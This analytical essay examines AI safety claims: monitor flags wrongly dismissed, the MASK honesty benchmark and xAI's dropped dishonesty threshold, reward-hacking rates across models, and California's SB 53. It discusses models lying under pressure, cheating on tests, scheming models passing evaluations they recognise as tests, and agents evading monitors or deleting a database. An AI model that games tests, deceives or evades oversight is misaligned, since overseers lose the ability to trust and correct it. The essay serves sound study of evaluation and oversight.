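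Automated monitors correctly flagged some of the flawed environments in Anthropic's real training, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or why the reviewers were wrong. It says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and that every flag needed a person's decision. Dismissing a flag lets training continue without anyone having to repair the environment.

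Mistakes like these also distort the monitor's measured accuracy. Suppose it flags 100 environments, 60 flawed and 40 fine, and the reviewers correctly dismiss the 40 fine ones but also dismiss 20 of the flawed ones.

| Invented example | Flags upheld | Flags dismissed | Apparent share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' decisions | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 40 | 40% |

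A manager who sees that 60% of the flags are false alarms might well make the monitor less sensitive. The monitor would then miss more flawed environments, but because reviewers never see what it misses, the records would show only that there were fewer false alarms.

The same thing could happen to a monitor sold as accident prevention. Customers notice every interruption, and some will report a correct block as a false alarm because it stopped something they wanted done. If the vendor adjusts the monitor to satisfy them, its recorded false-positive rate will fall whether or not it has become more accurate. Detection would probably suffer most for harm that looks like ordinary work, which a busy reviewer is most likely to approve.

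Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and plans to make the monitors more precise by working with the people who build the environments. This should reduce false alarms, but the builders also have an interest in keeping their environments running. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision could check a random sample of the dismissed flags. In the invented example, rechecking 10 of the 60 would turn up at least one flawed environment about 99% of the time, if the second reviewer judged them correctly.

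## xAI's honesty threshold and the charge of safety-washing

A developer can publish accurate figures and still give a false impression of safety. Safety-washing means claiming progress on a safety problem without evidence of it. The term comes from "greenwashing", in which companies advertise themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Adam Scholl used "safety-washing" as the title of a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

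### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the word a narrower, testable meaning: presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. Larger models do better on most tests, and if those include a safety benchmark, a developer can advertise its next model as safer without having done any safety work.

To find out which benchmarks had this weakness, the researchers gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale and combined them into the single number that best separated the models (the first principal component). For chat models, this number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models twice, by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Spearman's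 correlation. When there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 – 6Σg² / (m(m² – 1)),

where m is the number of models and g is the gap between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and unrelated ones give about 0%.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |

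Developers used both benchmarks to measure alignment with human preferences. But the capability tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%, so the two benchmarks behaved much like capability tests. This isn't very surprising, since people prefer cleverer answers.

Safety-washing in this sense doesn't require bad faith. Ren and colleagues blamed much of the confusion on researchers often choosing problems based on verbal arguments that have equally convincing counterarguments. They listed, without endorsing, the argument that alignment research has become "business alignment", which serves customers' preferences about things like code completion.

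The researchers also observed that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. This matters for anyone who promotes control measures as accident prevention. In the cost example, the firm's agents make 100 harmful mistakes a year and its monitor misses 17. If the firm switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes, the same monitor will miss only eight or nine. A vendor that credited its monitor with the improvement would be safety-washing, and the new model might be more dangerous than the old one if it schemed.

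### How MASK measures lying

Some of the same researchers later built a benchmark that avoids this problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty, which is saying what you believe, from accuracy, which is believing what is true. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87.3%), but honesty fell (a correlation of –59.9%). A developer therefore can't expect a better MASK score just from training a larger model.

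MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each one pressures a model to say something false, then checks its answer without the pressure. In an example quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. In a separate conversation, the model gets a neutral question about the same fact. If it answers yes to the tourist and no to the neutral question, it has lied.

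In the full procedure, the testers ask the neutral question three times, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no, to check that the model's belief is consistent. Another AI model then determines what each answer commits the tested model to. The automated results matched human labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to stand by an earlier lie.

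The dishonesty rate is the share of all examples in which the model lies. If the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief, the example doesn't count as a lie. MASK also doesn't measure deception by omission.

These rules let a model lower its dishonesty rate without becoming more honest. Suppose it lies in 60% of examples, tells the truth in 20% and dodges in 20%. If its developer trains it to dodge in half the cases where it used to lie, its dishonesty rate falls to 30%, but it still tells the truth only 20% of the time. Dodging is usually better than lying, but a customer who saw only the dishonesty rate would think the model had changed more than it had.

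### The threshold

xAI, which develops the Grok models, adopted MASK in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025. Under the heading of loss of control, xAI (2025) set as its criterion for deployment "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

xAI explained that exact scenarios for losing control of AI are speculative and hard to specify. It therefore measured tendencies that might make such scenarios worse, mainly deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). It acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and said it planned to add thresholds on other benchmarks.

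The framework also relied on everyday evidence. xAI wrote that its models did not show high levels of concerning tendencies in real-world settings, and it counted public scrutiny of Grok on the social network X as a way of finding and reducing risks. Users of X can complain about a false or offensive post, but they cannot easily tell when a model behaves well in public because it is hiding its aims.

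Within about a week, xAI released a model that failed the threshold, a fast model for coding agents described in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). According to the AI Lab Watch post, the card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the model posed a low risk because it had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that its MASK result was not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. The post objected that the rule made no exception for weaker models or particular uses. Exempting a coding model is also odd when the concern is loss of control, because coding agents can do far more on their own than chatbots can, and one of them deleted PocketOS's database.

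Another model passed narrowly, and only when it reasoned before answering. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives its rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. If xAI used the 1,000 public examples, sampling error alone would give the 47% a range of about 44% to 50%.

xAI has since dropped the threshold. In a renamed framework of December 30, 2025, xAI (2025) kept it word for word. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still treated loss of control as one of two main areas of risk in April. But in the version that took effect on June 30, xAI (2026) named neither MASK nor any numerical limit on dishonesty. It now says it uses a set of behavioural tests, simulated deployments in sandboxes and monitoring after release, and that it will proceed only if the risks are "acceptable". These methods are better suited to loss of control than a quiz about woolly mammoths, but an outsider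 can no longer tell whether a given model has failed.

### What a pass would show

A model could have lied in as many as 749 of 1,500 examples and still passed xAI's threshold. Eight of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues list would have passed, including GPT-4o at 44.5%. Only DeepSeek-V3 (53.5%) and xAI's own Grok 2 (63%) would have failed. The AI Lab Watch post called the limit far too high even if MASK measured something relevant, and noted that Grok 2 answered honestly in just 14% of examples.

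Lowering the limit wouldn't fix the main problem, because MASK measures a different kind of dishonesty from scheming. In its examples, the prompt pushes the model towards a particular falsehood, and a model that complies is putting helpfulness ahead of honesty. A scheming model lies for its own purposes. It might refuse to invent a statistic for a press release and still conceal what it is doing to its developer's code.

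A scheming model that recognises a test and wants its developer to release it also has a reason to answer honestly and pass. The examples aren't hard to recognise as tests. One commenter on the post thought every leading model would probably see that the zoo question was a test, and the post's author agreed that a model would suspect it.

Bayes' rule shows how little a pass can establish in that case:

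odds of scheming after a pass = odds before × (chance that a scheming model passes / chance that another model passes).

Passing the threshold is evidence against scheming only if scheming models are less likely to pass than others. Suppose 1% of models scheme and 80% of ordinary models pass, as in the list of ten. If 95% of scheming models pass because they are careful, a pass raises the chance that a model is scheming from 1% to about 1.2%. If schemers are clumsier and only 40% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.5%. Both pass rates for schemers are invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

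The post also argued that developers who optimise for a low dishonesty rate will make the rate less meaningful, as the dodging example shows. It also complained that xAI didn't say whether "deployment" included use inside the company. This gap looks more serious after the Hugging Face incident, in which a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. The post favoured control measures and investigations of a model's alignment over a benchmark that a developer runs once before release.

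The best defence of the threshold is that a measurable rule is better than none. AI Lab Watch could not have shown that xAI broke its rule if the rule had not contained a number and xAI had not published the result. The researchers also found that honesty doesn't rise with compute, so xAI had chosen a benchmark on which it would have to work to improve. Ordinary customers benefit too from a model that won't invent figures when a prompt encourages it to.

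This is a good defence of an honesty standard, and xAI could have published the limit as one. xAI faces the charge of safety-washing because it put the limit under loss of control, where it was the only numerical condition. The charge would be harder to make if xAI had treated the 71.9% as a reason to delay.

### Everyday cheating rates

Newer figures are closer to what agents do at work. On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that sells safety testing and monitoring, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

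TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A customer choosing a coding agent should care about these numbers, because a model that cheats delivers work that only appears finished. Gray Swan points out that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that meets 100 independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

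Gray Swan goes further and argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where more is at stake. Two findings give this some support. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on minor cheating also became more likely to cheat in other contexts. Anthropic found that training on environments that allow cheating can produce a model that attacks other systems. A rate of 50.9% is therefore a reason to look more closely at how Grok 4.7 was trained.

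Grok 4.7's cheating rate doesn't show that it is scheming, because a model can cheat openly just to get a high score. A low rate is even weaker evidence about scheming, because a scheming model trying to gain its developer's trust would avoid cheating in tests and might score as well as GPT-6.2 Astra or better. The average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario.

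Changing the conditions can raise a low rate considerably. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which agents could choose between a safe tool that kept failing and a harmful one that worked. OpenAI's o3 chose the harmful tool 2.2% of the time without pressure and 10.5% of the time under the greatest pressure. When the testers also gave the harmful tool an innocent name, the figure rose to 40.3%.

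CheatBench, a rival benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranks the models differently. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, and Grok cheated most, at 78%. OpenAI models took the first four places in Gray Swan's test, but any on CheatBench's list must have cheated at least 39% of the time, the second-lowest rate. The two lists may not cover the same model versions, but a buyer should still be wary of treating a score from either benchmark as a fixed property of a model. Grok and Gemini models cheated a lot on both.

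These results also bear on the 2024 study. If cheating depended only on capability, a low cheating rate would be open to the same criticism as a high MT-Bench score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, also affect how much a model cheats, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A developer that achieves a low rate has therefore probably done something to reduce cheating.

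iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". Developers who compete on a published rate might fix the training tasks that reward cheating, or might train against signs of cheating, as Google did by accident. Mantas Mazeika, who helped build CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be teaching some models to evade their monitors.

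### Four questions about a safety claim

Suppose a developer announces that its monitor blocked 10,000 harmful actions last year and would therefore stop a scheming model. Four questions help to judge such a claim.

The 10,000 actions the developer sampled came from ordinary use, so they are nearly all accidents, along with some false alarms. They provide little evidence about actions that an agent chose because the monitor was likely to miss them.

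An announcement that a monitor blocked 10,000 harmful actions would read the same whether there were 10,100 or 50,000 in total, so readers also need to know whether anyone searched for the ones it missed. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, handled this better when it used a monitor to count cheating in its own tests. It compared the monitor's results with cases of cheating that people had identified, estimated how many the monitor missed, and described its cheating rates as lower bounds.

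A model might behave differently because of a test, and a scheming model might have done nothing wrong all year because it was waiting for a better opportunity. Apollo Research's test of auto mode avoided this problem by using recorded sessions.

A change in the number of blocks doesn't test the developer's claim, because the developer can attribute a rise to its monitor catching more and a fall to its agents behaving better.

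| | xAI's MASK threshold | AISI's cheating rates | Apollo's test of auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures sampled | Lies that a prompt encourages | Rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests | Attacks written by testers |
| Search for misses | MASK's makers checked 150 examples by hand | Yes, against cases that people had found | Yes, with attacks Anthropic had not seen |
| Could the model adapt to the test? | Yes | Yes | No, but it also couldn't choose the attacks |
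| Result that would count against the claim | A rate of 50% or more | Less cheating than the monitor reported | A high miss rate on the unseen attacks |

xAI did well on the last question, because it named the failing result in advance, but it then released a model that failed. AISI claims only a minimum, so further cheating would show that its monitor had missed some without contradicting its conclusion. Anthropic's warning that auto mode's 7% miss rate applies only to Apollo's artificial attacks answers the question about sampling plainly, though readers may still expect more from the figure, as they do from a clean audit.

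The developer with 10,000 blocks could make a better claim. It could hire an outside team to devise 200 acts of sabotage and announce beforehand that it will not let its agents work unattended if the monitor misses more than ten. Passing the test would show only that the monitor can stop the sabotage that team thought of. But the test could show the claim to be false, and the developer would already have said what it would do in that case.

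### California's rule on misleading statements

Some safety-washing is now illegal in California. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Frontier developers are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law also bars large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

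The definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, is narrow. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
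- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Most claims about accident prevention fall outside this definition. A developer that exaggerated how many database deletions its monitor prevents would not break this rule, though it might break ordinary consumer law. The rule could apply if the developer said the same record proves its model could not escape and cause a disaster. Companies that sell monitors are covered only if they also train models of that size.

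The rule also exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly believed its accident record ruled out scheming would therefore still have to show that the belief was reasonable. Answers to the four questions above would be useful evidence of whether it was.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which applies to large frontier developers and can reach $1 million per violation. For a company that large, the publicity would probably matter more than the fine. A customer who relied on a misleading claim cannot use this provision to recover a loss.

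Grok Code Fast 1 came out before the law took effect, and xAI disclosed the 71.9% itself, so the release was not a violation. But if a large developer with the same threshold released such a model today and said it had followed its framework, the attorney general could check that claim by comparing the model's result with the threshold. Under xAI's current framework, the attorney general would have to argue about whether a risk was "acceptable". Nothing indicates that xAI removed the threshold for this reason, but a law that punishes developers for misdescribing their compliance gives them some incentive to write rules that are hard to break.
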